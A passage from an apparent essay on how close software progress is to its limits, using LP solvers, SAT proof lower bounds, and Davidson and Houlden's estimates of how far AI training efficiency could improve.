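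An LP solver must at least read the problem, which limits how much faster it can get. The production-planning model that took CPLEX 1.0 almost 30 days has 1,584,000 variables, so its data contain at least that many numbers. A computer that reads 100 million numbers a second would need about 0.016 seconds to read them. The fastest run in Bixby and Rothberg's comparison took 59.1 seconds, so solvers could become at most about 3,700 times faster on that computer. That is about 12 doublings, in addition to the 15 that software had already provided. The real limit is probably lower, since most variables appear in several constraints and the solver also has to do some calculation.

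In SAT, the limit on progress depends on the method as well as the formula. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs of the kind clause learning produces become exponentially long for some simple formulas. One family of these formulas encodes the false claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two in the same hole. Better data structures or restart rules can't avoid these long proofs, but a solver that can count pigeons and holes refutes the claim immediately. A field close to the limit of its current method can therefore still have another burst of progress with a new one.

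Nobody knows how far AI software is from its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate that an AI system able to automate AI research would take 100 to 1 million times as much computation to train as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They think learning could also become 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficient as it is in humans, because people see little data and brains must satisfy biological constraints. Together, these estimates leave room for training efficiency to improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this range involves a fair amount of guesswork and that the improvement would be much larger than any measured for AI training so far.

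Their model lowers r by the same amount with each doubling of software, until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress then starts to slow. Their central estimate puts the ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, so this would happen after a gain of roughly a hundredfold. If r stayed near 1.2 until the ceiling was close, progress would accelerate for much longer. Chess, SAT and LP can't show which path is more realistic, because none of them has a record of how returns fall near a known limit.
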